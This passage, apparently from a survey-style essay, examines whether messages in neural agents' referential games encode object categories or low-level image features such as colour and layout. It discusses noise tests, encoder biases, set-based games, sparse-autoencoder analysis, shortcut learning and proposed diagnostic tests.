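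In game D, the five messages sorted the objects perfectly by colour. If five colours are equally common, the distractor shares the target's colour a fifth of the time, and the receiver then has to guess. Agents that communicate only colour should therefore win 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%, of rounds, and these agents won 89.9%. Communicating shape as well would have distinguished the target from the distractor in most of the rounds they lost.

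The probes recovered much more information from the sender's vectors than its messages conveyed. In games C and D, position was useless to the receiver, but a probe still recovered it with more than 85% accuracy. In game A, a probe recovered shape with 90% accuracy, although the messages described position. A probe on the encoder therefore shows what information the sender could have used, which may differ from what its messages convey.

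The same study found that the choice of distractors matters even without visual input. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the agents 463 everyday concepts as lists of attributes, such as "has a tail". When they drew the four distractors at random, objects that shared a message resembled each other, with a median similarity of 0.43 for messages of up to five symbols. When they drew distractors that tend to appear with the target in real photographs, such as a sheep beside a goat, the median fell to 0.17. The agents had to tell similar objects apart, so they had less reason to group them under one message. Denamganaï argues more generally that uniformly drawn distractors require only coarse messages.

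Distractors also affect how good a code appears to be. Omoto and Taniguchi note that the same message and listener can score very differently depending on how many distractors there are and whether they look like the target.

### Biases in the encoder

The agents in games C and D might have encoded colour because of the scenes or because of how convolutional networks process images. In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) examined the second possibility by changing which objects the encoder represented as similar. Each picture showed an object in a plain room. Four colours, four sizes and four shapes made 64 kinds of object, while the wall, floor and viewing angle varied freely. The receiver chose among three pictures, and its picture of the target could have a different background from the sender's. Each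 message had three symbols from a vocabulary of four, exactly enough to give each of the 64 kinds its own message.

The researchers first trained each encoder to classify the 64 kinds, then froze it for the game. An ordinary classifier learns from a target vector $y_0$ that puts all its weight on the correct class. Ohmer and colleagues moved some of the weight to related classes,

$$y = \sigma y_r + (1-\sigma) y_0,$$

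where $y_r$ spreads its weight evenly over the other classes that share one property with the object. With $\sigma = 0.6$ and colour as the property, a picture of a tiny red cube counted 40% as a tiny red cube, and the other 60% went to the 15 other kinds of red object. The encoder then gave similar vectors to all red objects. They made other encoders biased towards size, towards shape, and towards all three at once.

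An unmodified encoder already had a strong bias toward colour. Ohmer and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the similarities between its object representations with a template in which two objects are alike only if they share a colour, and the score was 0.63. The scores for size and shape were 0.10 and 0.06, although the classification task had treated the three properties equally. The researchers suggest that colour is easier to pick up because images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels.

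The language followed the encoder. To measure how much the messages $M$ revealed about a property $O_a$, the researchers used

$$E(O_a, M) = 1 - \frac{H(O_a \mid M)}{H(O_a)},$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. The score is 0 if the messages reveal nothing about the property and 1 if they determine it. When both agents had a bias towards one property, the average score was 0.87 for that property and 0.47 for the others. The sender's bias mattered more than the receiver's. Agents with the ordinary encoder talked mostly about colour, as the agents in games C and D had.

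Success rates varied little despite these differences. Pairs with a single bias won 91 to 94% of new games, pairs with the ordinary encoder won 96%, and pairs with all three biases won 97%. A quick calculation shows why the range is narrow. A code that perfectly encoded two of the three properties and omitted the third would fail to distinguish the target from a given distractor only 3 times in 63, so it would win about 95% of the time. Agents could therefore ignore shape and still appear to have nearly mastered the game.

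Communication also changed the encoders. When Ohmer and colleagues let the encoders keep learning during the game, an agent with an ordinary encoder that talked with a shape-biased partner came to represent shape better and lost some of its bias towards colour. The agents' encoders also represented the three properties together more faithfully than before, but only when the classification task continued alongside the game. Without that task, the encoders still shifted towards whatever the messages described.

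These experiments show that the encoder strongly affects which of several properties agents communicate. They are weaker evidence about whether agents use concepts, because colour and size are themselves low-level features and the researchers had trained every encoder on the 64 categories before the game began. The researchers also did not test the agents on noise.

### Messages about sets of pictures

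In all the games so far, the receiver has to identify a single target, so any detail that distinguishes it is enough. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, had the sender describe a set instead. In their "set reference" game, both agents see the same pictures, several of which are targets that share a concept, such as different red triangles. In the "concept" game, the sender and receiver see different examples of the concept. The receiver judges each picture separately as a target or a distractor, so guessing scores 50%. The exact position of one triangle helps little, because the other triangles are in different positions.

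Using sets of targets also lets researchers determine what a message means. If the target is one blue circle, the message could mean "blue" or "blue circle", but if the targets are blue objects of several shapes, only "blue" fits.

Mu and Goodman used two datasets. The first had coloured shapes and 312 concepts, including combinations such as "blue or rectangle", with ten targets and ten distractors per game. The second had photographs of 200 bird species, with five of each. For comparison, they ran a reference game in which all the targets were copies of one picture. They measured how well messages matched concepts by adjusted mutual information,

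$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - I_0}{\max(H_M, H_C) - I_0},$$

where $I$ is the information that messages and concepts share, $I_0$ is the amount that a random assignment would share by chance, and $H_M$ and $H_C$ are the uncertainties about the message and the concept. Subtracting $I_0$ removes the inflation that affected the nMI scores in the previous section.

| Data and game | Success, familiar concepts | Success, new concepts | AMI |
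|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reference | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| Shapes, set reference | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Shapes, concept | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Birds, reference | 93% | 89% | 0.05 |
| Birds, set reference | 89% | 78% | 0.17 |
| Birds, concept | 88% | 73% | 0.26 |

Agents in the reference game had the highest success, but their messages had almost no link to the concepts. They sent many different messages for different red triangles, while agents in the concept game mostly used one. This comparison is fairer for shapes than for birds, because "concept" meant the attribute list of one individual bird in the reference game but the species in the other two games. The AMI scores for birds therefore compare messages with different labels depending on the game.

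As the number of targets grew, similar concepts received more similar messages on both datasets. With only one target, showing the agents different images made the messages more systematic for birds but not for shapes, so this technique from earlier studies was not reliable by itself.

Mu and Goodman also moved trained agents from one game to another. Agents trained on sets of shapes scored 91% in the reference game. Those trained on the reference game scored 56% in the set game and 50% in the concept game, even though the researchers limited this test to the 30 combinations of shape and colour that the reference game covers, such as "red triangle". With birds, agents trained on the reference game scored 64% in the set game and 56% in the concept game. Mu and Goodman conclude that the reference agents conveyed spurious patterns in the pictures, and cite Bouchacourt and Baroni.

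This is indirect evidence for low-level codes. If the messages had encoded "red triangle" in a form the receiver could interpret, the agents should have done far better than chance. But the sender averages the vectors of all the targets before it composes a message, and a sender trained on identical copies had never been given the average of ten different pictures, so it may have failed partly because the input was unfamiliar. Mu and Goodman did not run the game on noise, which would have been a more direct check.

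In an appendix, they report a shortcut in their own games. Agents playing with sets of shapes easily settled on codes that used colour and ignored shape, with a success rate of at most about 83%. To get past this, they made the sender explore more by choosing some of its symbols at random during training. The final agents in the concept game still averaged only about 82% over familiar and new concepts, so the success rate alone could not show that these agents had learned anything beyond colour.

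### Learning one concept at a time

*CtD* ("composition through decomposition") extended the idea of sets. In the first stage of training, the sender sees 20 pictures that share one concept, such as "blue", and the receiver must find another example among 20 distractors. The sender averages the pictures' 20 vectors and replaces the result with the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that serve as words. In the second stage, the targets share several concepts, and the sender describes them by combining words from the codebook.

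The researchers scored the result by finding the best one-to-one pairing of words with human concepts and counting how often the words fitted it. On coloured shapes, agents that went through both stages won 99% of games and had a perfect match score of 1.00. Agents that skipped the first stage won 26% of games and scored 0.47. Both groups used the same kind of codebook, so a discrete list of words was not enough to produce concepts.

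Photographs were harder. The researchers used a pretrained encoder and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. In the second stage, they compared a sender that saw 20 pictures of, say, a cat with a banana to a sender that saw only one such picture.

| Pictures shown to the sender | Games won | Match with concepts | Distinct messages for 26 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.4% | 0.638 | 97 |
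| 1 | 92.2% | 0.357 | 322 |

Here too, the agents whose messages carried more category content won fewer games, but the reason must differ from the one in Mihai and Hare's game. In their game, an agent that named only the class would win about 7% of the time, because many distractors share the target's class. In this game, no distractor fits the target's phrase, so agents that named both objects correctly would win every time. The agents that saw 20 pictures lost games because they had not learned the concepts well enough, while those that saw one picture did better by describing that picture in other ways.

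Both kinds of set game need someone to sort the pictures by concept beforehand. *CtD* acknowledges as a limitation that this sorting directs the network towards the concepts that interest the sorter. The researchers also set the number of words to match the number of concepts. The resulting codes show that agents can learn a designer's categories through a game, but are weaker evidence that agents would find such categories unaided.

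Neither study used the noise test, but one experiment in *CtD* comes close to testing for low-level codes. The researchers described each object in five words, such as "circle, red, massive, classic, ceramic", and turned the description into a QR code. The image contains all the concepts, but people can't see them. After both stages of training, agents won 96% of games with a concept match of only 0.17, close to random. In one example, changing "ceramic" to "leather" changed all five symbols of the message. When agents received the same descriptions as plain attribute lists, they won 100% of games with a perfect concept match.

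The QR codes also exposed a weakness in AMI, which was 1.00 even for the agents whose words matched almost nothing. Each description had just one QR code, so any protocol that gave each picture its own message would score perfectly. AMI doesn't have this problem with Mu and Goodman's shapes, because many different pictures show a red triangle.

In the first stage, the targets shared only one word. In one version, both agents saw 20 targets and 20 distractors, and their symbols matched the hidden words well, with a score of 0.89. There was no visible object to recognise, so the agents must have either picked up patterns of black and white squares or memorised individual QR codes. A symbol can therefore match a human label such as "triangle" even if the sender isn't responding to anything a person would call a triangle.

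## What the noise test can and cannot show

A score on noise can mislead, just as a match between symbols and labels did with the QR codes. Dessì and colleagues count chance-level play on noise as a pass, but a code that ignores objects can also score at chance, and one that carries category information can score well above it.

### What success on noise establishes

To win on noise, the sender has to give different messages to different noise images, and the receiver has to draw the same distinctions. Success therefore shows that the code can work without objects, and it gives a lower limit on how finely the sender divides the noise. Dessì and colleagues' agents trained on identical copies had two noise scores, 43.4% and 84.7%, in games with 128 candidates. By the hash formula from earlier, agents need at least about 64 equally common symbols to reach the first score and about 370 to reach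 the second.

Agents that succeed on noise may still use a code that carries category information when they look at photographs. Suppose a sender writes 11 binary digits. The first indicates whether the picture shows a dog, and the other ten depend on fine pixel detail. On noise the first digit never changes, but the other ten still give 1,024 possible messages, enough to win 94% of games. The agents would do almost as well on noise as on photographs, even though their code identified every dog. A real example is the pair that won 43.4% of games on noise, whose symbols also had a significant link to ImageNet categories.

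### Low-level codes that score at chance

The next example and its numbers are illustrations and do not come from the papers. A sender reports only a picture's average colour, using 2,048 symbols that each cover a small range of average colours and are equally common among photographs. The receiver computes the average colour of every candidate and picks one in the right range. If both agents see identical copies, they win 97% of games with 128 photographs without recognising anything in them.

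On noise, the same agents fail. Each colour channel of a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. If these are independent numbers with a variance of 1, the channel's average varies from image to image with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{224 \times 224}} = \frac{1}{224} \approx 0.0045.$$

Suppose the average value of each colour channel varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages of noise images then vary about 110 times less. If each symbol covers a range about 0.1 wide in each channel, and one range is centred on zero, the edges of that range are 11 of the noise images' standard deviations from zero. Every noise image then gets the same symbol, and the agents win one game in 128. Even if the edges ran exactly through zero in all three channels, the noise images would split into only eight groups, and the agents would win about 6% of games.

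A code for coarse layout, such as "dark in the middle, pale at the edges", has the same problem. The average over a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels has a standard deviation of $1/k$, which is only 0.036 for a 28-pixel square. The noise test is therefore good at catching codes that depend on exact pixels, but it often misses those that depend on broad areas of colour or brightness.

Agents can also score at chance because their networks respond to all noise in the same way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often drift towards one constant value as its inputs become less like the training data. This happened on eight datasets, in convolutional networks and transformers, though not for every kind of unusual input. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers,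 so the output came mostly from fixed constants. A sender that behaved like this would emit one symbol for all noise, whatever its symbols meant on photographs. Dessì and colleagues' agents trained on identical copies did tell noise images apart, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

Third, the sender may use many symbols on noise while the receiver no longer follows the same rule. Dessì and colleagues report that the similarity structures of the sender's and receiver's visual features always correlated at 0.96 or higher on their photographs. But agents with separate encoders did much worse on noise when trained on identical copies, so close agreement on photographs does not guarantee agreement on noise.

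Finally, a pair may be poor at the game, like the one with the informed sender, which scored at chance on noise but won only 31% of its games on photographs. Dessì and colleagues say that passing the test is "not sufficient" to show that symbols have human-meaningful referents.

Counting the distinct symbols the sender emits on noise would separate some of these cases. A single symbol for every noise input would suggest collapse, or a protocol that encodes a property that barely varies in noise. If the sender emits hundreds of symbols but success stays at chance, that would suggest the agents disagree.

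### Seven frozen encoders, all at chance

Mahaut and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) made the most detailed attempt to go beyond the noise test. They tested whether different vision systems, such as those in self-driving cars from two makers, could learn to refer to the same object. They used seven pretrained encoders, four convolutional and three based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers. Five had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, one had trained on the COCO collection, and one had learned from ImageNet without labels.

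The researchers froze all seven encoders and trained only small layers on top. The sender's layer turned the encoder's vector into a message of 16 or 64 continuous numbers, and the receiver's layers turned each candidate into a vector as long as the message. The receiver chose the candidate whose vector was closest to the message by cosine similarity. Each game had 64 candidates, and both agents saw the same copy of the target.

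Mahaut and colleagues trained sender-receiver pairs with the same type of encoder, pairs with different types, and a population in which every sender played with every receiver. The table gives the average percentage of games won with 64-number messages.

| Agents | Random distractors | All candidates from one class | Celebrity faces | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same encoder type | 98.6 | 47.4 | 98.1 | chance |
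| Different encoder types | 99.2 | 48.6 | 48.1 | chance |
| Population | 98.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 | chance |
| Guessing | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

We learn little about the code from near-perfect success against random distractors, because by the hash formula any code with 1,000 equally common values would win 97% of such games. The one-class test, with 32 candidates, is more informative. An agent that knew only the class would win 3.1% of the time, but average success ranged from 31 to 49% across the three kinds of pairing and both message lengths. The messages must therefore have carried information about differences within a class, which for dogs could be the breed, the pose, or the brightness of the wall behind the dog.

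The results on faces make the noise result harder to interpret. Pairs with the same encoder type won 98.1% of games in which every candidate was a face, even though they had trained on ImageNet pictures. Mahaut and colleagues conjecture that pairs with different encoders do worse on faces because they are less likely to settle on low-level features that help with such fine distinctions. If so, the same-encoder pairs probably used low-level features, yet they too scored at chance on noise.

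Chance performance is weak evidence here for another reason, which also came up with the 2018 and 2021 noise tests. The frozen encoder may give nearly the same vector to all noise images, whatever the agents' code depends on. Comparing how far apart the encoder's vectors are for noise images and for photographs would test this.

The average-colour example needs adjusting for continuous messages, which can preserve very small differences. Mahaut and colleagues found that small changes to a message often changed the receiver's choice. Adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced accuracy by 22%, and rounding every number to 0 or 1 reduced it to near chance. Agents that transmitted average colour precisely enough might still tell noise images apart. But if those images are 110 times more alike than photographs, the sender and receiver would have to match about 110 times more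 closely, and training on photographs does little to encourage such precision.

### A sparse autoencoder for messages

Mahaut and colleagues also tried to read the messages directly. Individual numbers in a message had no obvious meaning, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, found no small set of directions that held most of the information. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list.

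The method has four steps. First, the researchers collect the sender's messages for its training photographs. Each message $m$ is a list of 64 numbers. Second, the autoencoder expands it to 1,024 numbers,

$$h = \max(0,\, W_1 m + b_1),$$

where the maximum replaces every negative value with zero. Third, the autoencoder tries to rebuild the message from those numbers as $\hat m = W_2 h + b_2$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

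$$\lVert m - \hat m\rVert^2 + 0.01 \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt message. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to leave most of them at zero. With 1,024 features and only a few active at a time, each can specialise in a pattern that recurs across messages.

The fourth step is to interpret each feature. The researchers find the photographs whose messages lie closest to a vector with only that feature switched on, and a person describes what those photographs have in common. Many of the 1,024 features had the same nearest photographs, so there were fewer distinct meanings than features. The published examples come from one pair, a VGG sender and a transformer receiver, which Mahaut and colleagues describe as representative.

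The step from photographs to a description is the weak point, because similar pictures usually have several things in common and the autoencoder doesn't indicate which of these affected the message.

### Black dogs on white backgrounds

In the main example, the images closest to one feature all show black dogs on white backgrounds. The dogs belong to several breeds and more than one ImageNet class, and one image is a drawing. Mahaut and colleagues then searched two other collections for the closest matches to the same feature. In Places205, a collection of scenes, most matches had dark objects, such as people in black clothes or killer whales, and white backgrounds, such as snow or a tablecloth. None showed a dog. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the matches tended to have dark backgrounds or show people with dark skin, and one person wore make-up depicting an animal.

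The feature could mean "black dog", or it could mean "dark shape on a pale background", with dogs appearing because ImageNet has so many of them. The original row favours the first reading, because ImageNet also has black shoes and cameras photographed on white, and a feature that ignored the kind of object should have matched some of them. The matches in Places205 favour the second, but only weakly. If that collection has few close-ups of dogs, even a feature for black dogs on white would have other things as its closest matches. A better test would use a collection with both brown dogs on grass and black handbags on white, and check which are closer to the feature.

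Mahaut and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that features may capture combinations of simpler properties, including foreground and background colours, and that pictures from other collections match only some of those properties. Other features look more tied to objects. One grouped pictures of aeroplanes, and its closest matches in Places205 also had an aeroplane in the centre, though they may also have had a blue sky. Another grouped vehicles and metro stations with large animals, a mix that is hard to describe by either colour or kind.

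The agents' mistakes are better evidence for the semantic reading. In a large majority of the errors that Mahaut and colleagues inspected, the receiver picked another picture of the target's class. In one case it chose a photograph of a rocket when the target was a drawing of one. If the receiver ignored class, only about one error in 1,000 would land on the target's class, since there were 1,000 equally common classes. Similar colours within a class could raise that rate, but probably not to a majority. The class information may come from the encoders, most of which had learned those classes, but it did affect the receiver's choice.

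The researchers also altered the pictures shown to both agents, using training photographs on which the receivers had made no errors. Turning the photographs grey, shifting their colours or resizing them reduced success somewhat, and blurring them reduced it far more. Mahaut and colleagues note that this matches human vision, because people can still recognise a dog in a grey photograph but may not in a badly blurred one.

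Success on grey pictures is evidence against a code that depends on hue, but a brightness code would also work on them, since a black dog on snow is still dark on pale. The agents' difficulty with blur is more informative, and is good evidence against the simplest colour-layout reading. Blurring hardly changes a picture's average colour or its broad light and dark areas, so a code based only on coarse layout should still have worked well.

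It is weaker evidence for objects, because blur also removes texture and fine edges. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, though modern training methods and architectures can reduce this reliance considerably. Blur destroys local shape, so it may have damaged the encoders' vectors before they reached the agents' own layers. Almost any code built on those vectors would then have performed worse.

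The messages most likely carried both kinds of information. The errors show that class had a strong influence, while the matches in other collections suggest that brightness and background mattered too. The paper's abstract reports only "some evidence" that the code captures high-level semantic features, but Ochiai and colleagues later cite the study as showing that it does.

### Tools that start from labels or from visual features

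*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) uses an algorithm instead of a person who looks at pictures. The algorithm needs multi-symbol messages, along with images that people have already labelled with attributes. It groups the messages by the value of one attribute, such as activity, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. If several positions qualify, it records the combination. It then discards any position that has the same symbol in all groups, since that position can't distinguish one value from another. The result is a list of "rules" linking patterns of symbols to attributes.

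On photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas, the agents won about 95% of their games. Topographic similarity was close to zero, so similar pictures did not tend to get similar messages. The algorithm still found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender, including one that linked a particular sequence of symbols to skateboarding.

That rule could reflect the activity, but photographs of skateboarders also tend to share a crouching figure and grey concrete. The algorithm can only report attributes on its list, and nobody had listed concrete or average brightness. A code for average colour could produce rules that appear to be about objects and activities. If researchers added brightness to the list, the algorithm might find a rule for it too, but would not determine whether the sender was using brightness or the activity.

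Because the algorithm requires every message in a group to agree, it can miss real patterns and find accidental ones. A symbol that appears in 95 of 100 skateboarding messages gives no rule, although it would be very informative. A position that holds the same symbol in 98% of all messages can give a rule by accident, since it will be constant in a random group of 25 images about 60% of the time. Running the algorithm on shuffled messages would show how many rules to expect by chance, but Vanderplaetse and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They interpret high success with almost no topographic similarity as a sign of a language in which each whole message stands for one concept, but a hash code would produce the same result.

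Ochiai and colleagues (2026) compared messages with visual features as well as with labels. The agents in their captioning game receive no shared reward. The listener scores each proposed caption by how well it fits its own view, then learns from the caption it keeps. Captions have five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The researchers tested a pair of identical encoders, a pair of related encoders of different sizes, and a pair of very different encoders.

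One of their measures is how well a simple linear model predicts the encoder's features from an agent's captions, minus the score obtained with shuffled captions. This avoids the inflation that affects purity and normalised mutual information. Another control shows that measuring only agreement between agents can miss a collapse in their captions. When listeners accepted every proposal, the similarity structures of the two agents' captions still correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.87 in the normal game. But the agents used an average of only 3.5 distinct captions instead of 91, and the score for predicting visual features fell from 0.29 to 0.04.

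They also measured how many kinds of object a shared caption covered, using COCO's labels. The typical caption covered the equivalent of about nine equally common object categories with related encoders and about 21 with very different ones. (A single COCO picture can contain several objects, so even a precise caption would cover more than one.)

These measures would detect a code that carries no visual information, or one whose captions are too broad to name anything. They would not distinguish a code for objects from one for colour layout. The encoder's features reflect backgrounds and lighting as well as objects, so a caption meaning "mostly blue" would help predict them. That caption would also group pictures of surfers and boats, so it would appear to encode some object content. Ochiai and colleagues did not test noise or pictures with altered colours.

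### Checks that would separate the readings

The noise test, the autoencoder and the two later tools cannot show whether a protocol encodes objects or their appearance. In ordinary photographs, objects and appearances vary together, and in white noise both are missing. To tell which one a protocol encodes, researchers need images in which one changes and the other stays the same.

Researchers could keep the statistics of photographs but remove the objects. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. If researchers keep the strength of each wave but shift the waves at random, the new image keeps the photograph's average colour and its mix of coarse and fine detail, but has no recognisable object. To preserve the layout as well, they could divide a 224-pixel picture into an 8-by-8 mosaic and fill each square with its average colour. Agents that use average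 colour should win with either kind of image, and agents that use layout should win with mosaics.

The opposite approach is to keep real objects but make colour useless, by choosing distractors that show different objects in the same coarse colours. Mahaut and colleagues could find candidates with a method from one version of their training, which filled each game with the 63 images whose pixel values were closest to those of a chosen picture. Testing the original agents on such games, with pictures of the target's class removed, would show how far they depend on layout. For written descriptions of a language model's internal states, Denamganaï similarly recommends that evaluators use false alternatives as specific as the true description.

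Edited pictures allow the most direct comparison. The sender sees a black dog on snow. In one game, the receiver's copy of the target shows the same dog, recoloured brown, on green grass. In another, it shows a black handbag on snow, placed where the dog was and with the same colours. The table gives the expected results for three pure codes. Distractors are random unless stated.

| Test | Code for objects | Code for coarse colour and layout | Code for exact pixels |
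|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Chance | Near chance | Above chance |
| Mosaics of photographs | Near chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Distractors with other objects in the same coarse colours | Above chance | Near chance | Above chance |
| Receiver's copy has the same object in other colours | Above chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Receiver's copy has another object in the same colours | Near chance | Above chance | Near chance |

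No two columns are the same, so the full set of tests can distinguish codes that any single test would confuse. Real codes are likely to be mixtures, so the size of each score matters more than whether it beats chance. Offering the brown dog and the black handbag as rival candidates would show which property has more influence, but it would not show that the other has none. Burgert and colleagues suppress one cue at a time partly to avoid the problems of such forced choices.

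Two controls would make the results easier to trust. Researchers should first check whether a simple classifier trained on the frozen encoder's vectors can still identify the objects in the edited pictures. If it can't, the agents' failure may come from the encoder rather than their code. Researchers should also train a pair of agents behind the same encoder on plain coloured patches, so that their code can only describe colour, and give that pair every test. If the pair scores at chance on the mosaics, the mosaics can't be used to detect a colour code with that encoder.

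## What task success says about the concepts a network has learned

The hope that symbols would work like nouns rests on the inference that, because people would solve the picture game by recognising the objects, the agents that solve it must have something like our concepts of those objects. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "same strategy assumption" for the underlying idea that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy.

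Task success doesn't show that a network has learned the intended concept, because two rules that give the same answers earn the same reward, as "the dog" and "the brighter one" do when the dog is always brighter. The reward determines which inputs a network has to treat differently, but not which features it uses to tell them apart.

### One task, several rules

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore succeed by using shape, location or the number of white pixels. Theirs did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. Which rule is easiest to learn depends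 on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network would not have learned this shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use.

They define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. One of their real-world examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help make its predictions.

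A shortcut normally shows up as a failure on unusual data, but the 2018 agents aroused suspicion by succeeding on noise. Geirhos and colleagues give white noise as an example of a poor test for a network trained on natural images, because it has no right answer. The picture game does have a right answer with noise, since the receiver can still point to the target, but agents that could only name objects would not find it. Codes learned from identical copies of the target even did better on the more usual test, which uses new categories.

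Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, and argue that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its behaviour. This is a sensible default, but applying it requires knowing what is simple for that network. For agents that receive VGG's second-to-last layer, a "dog score" is as easy to compute as a meaningless score, so the rule gives little reason to favour either.

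### Useful features that people do not see

People can see a shortcut like the metal token, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied features that people do not notice. An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies because of a change too small for people to see. Ilyas and colleagues asked whether such changes exploit meaningless quirks of the network or real information about the classes.

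For a task with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that does not meet the second condition for any positive $\gamma$ is "non-robust".

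To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, they chose a new label for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then stored it with that label, though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

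| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the stricter test because, with random labels, the alterations might leave a faint trace of the new class in the visible features, and the network could learn from that. When every dog gets the label "cat", a network that relied on visible features would classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns that people do not see.

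These networks learned from class labels but still used features that people would not. Agents in an ordinary referential game have no labels, so their training does even less to favour features that people recognise.

### Newer vision models

Geirhos and colleagues also repeat a well-known claim that networks trained on ImageNet identify objects mainly by texture, so that a cat with an elephant's skin is classified as an elephant. The evidence came from images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also fills the background of these images, which gives it an unfair advantage. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and compared networks with twenty people.

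The claim that image classifiers rely mainly on texture was too strong. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away. It kept only 28% when each picture was cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the squares were shuffled, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled pictures, the same architecture with modern training kept 62%, and people kept 76%.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still reports that standard encoders mostly follow texture, though it uses the kind of conflicting image that Burgert and colleagues criticise. But both studies find that training involving text moves networks closer to human behaviour.

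*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. In one test, the models had to name 1,160 Pokémon characters from full-colour pictures and from plain silhouettes.

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |

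The scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by less than one point in colour but by more than 26 points on silhouettes. Someone who saw only the colour scores would have no reason to think the models depended on different features.

The test doesn't fully support Baranwal and colleagues' interpretation that the drops show reliance on texture. A silhouette also lacks eyes, markings and every line inside the outline, so people would probably do worse on it too. The researchers acknowledge that shrinking the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels may have contributed to the drops. For 16 open models, the drop averaged 35 points on one collection of pictures and less than one point on another, which contained thin objects. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

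Failure at a task can also mislead about what a network has learned. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a model asked to count the legs of animals with four or five legs. It was right 49.7% of the time, because it nearly always answered four. But a simple classifier trained on the output of the model's vision encoder distinguished the four-legged animals from the five-legged ones with 95.3% accuracy. The encoder had captured information about the extra leg, but the rest of the model did not use it.

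### Why agreement between the agents is weak evidence

The two 2018 networks learned together and earned rewards only when they coordinated, so their close agreement, with a score of 0.98, is not good grounds for treating each as confirming the other. Doing so would be reasonable if they had learned separately.

High task success and near-perfect agreement between the agents are compatible with almost any relation between their code and what the pictures show. Suppose, as a thought experiment not taken from the papers, that a trained pair plays with identical copies of pictures drawn at random from a fixed collection. We shuffle the collection to give each picture another as its stand-in, and both agents then respond to every picture as they used to respond to its stand-in. The pair wins exactly as often as before, because every combination of pictures is still equally likely. The RSA score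 between the agents is also unchanged, because the shuffle reorders both lists of similarities in the same way. But their agreement with the input falls to about zero.

Real networks could not learn an arbitrary shuffle that also worked on new photographs, so their codes keep some of the input's structure. The agents' agreement does not guarantee this structure, which comes from the encoder, the architecture and the training data.

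A similar problem arises in "model stitching", where researchers join the early layers of one already trained network to the late layers of another by training a small layer between them. If the combination performs well, they conclude that the two networks have compatible representations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that ordinary stitching can rely on shortcuts to align the networks, although the effect was much smaller for networks trained on the same task from different random seeds.

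Mahaut and colleagues also trained small layers to connect pretrained networks. The similarity between two frozen encoders did not significantly correlate with how accurately or how quickly the agents learned to communicate. Task success was therefore weak evidence of how similar the encoders were.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what separately trained networks share. They froze a group of agents that already had a code, added a newcomer with a different encoder, and trained only the newcomer's small layers. With messages of 64 numbers, every newcomer reached at least 90% accuracy. The code must therefore use information that many encoders supply. But the features found in the messages suggest that this information may include background and brightness as well as the kind of object.

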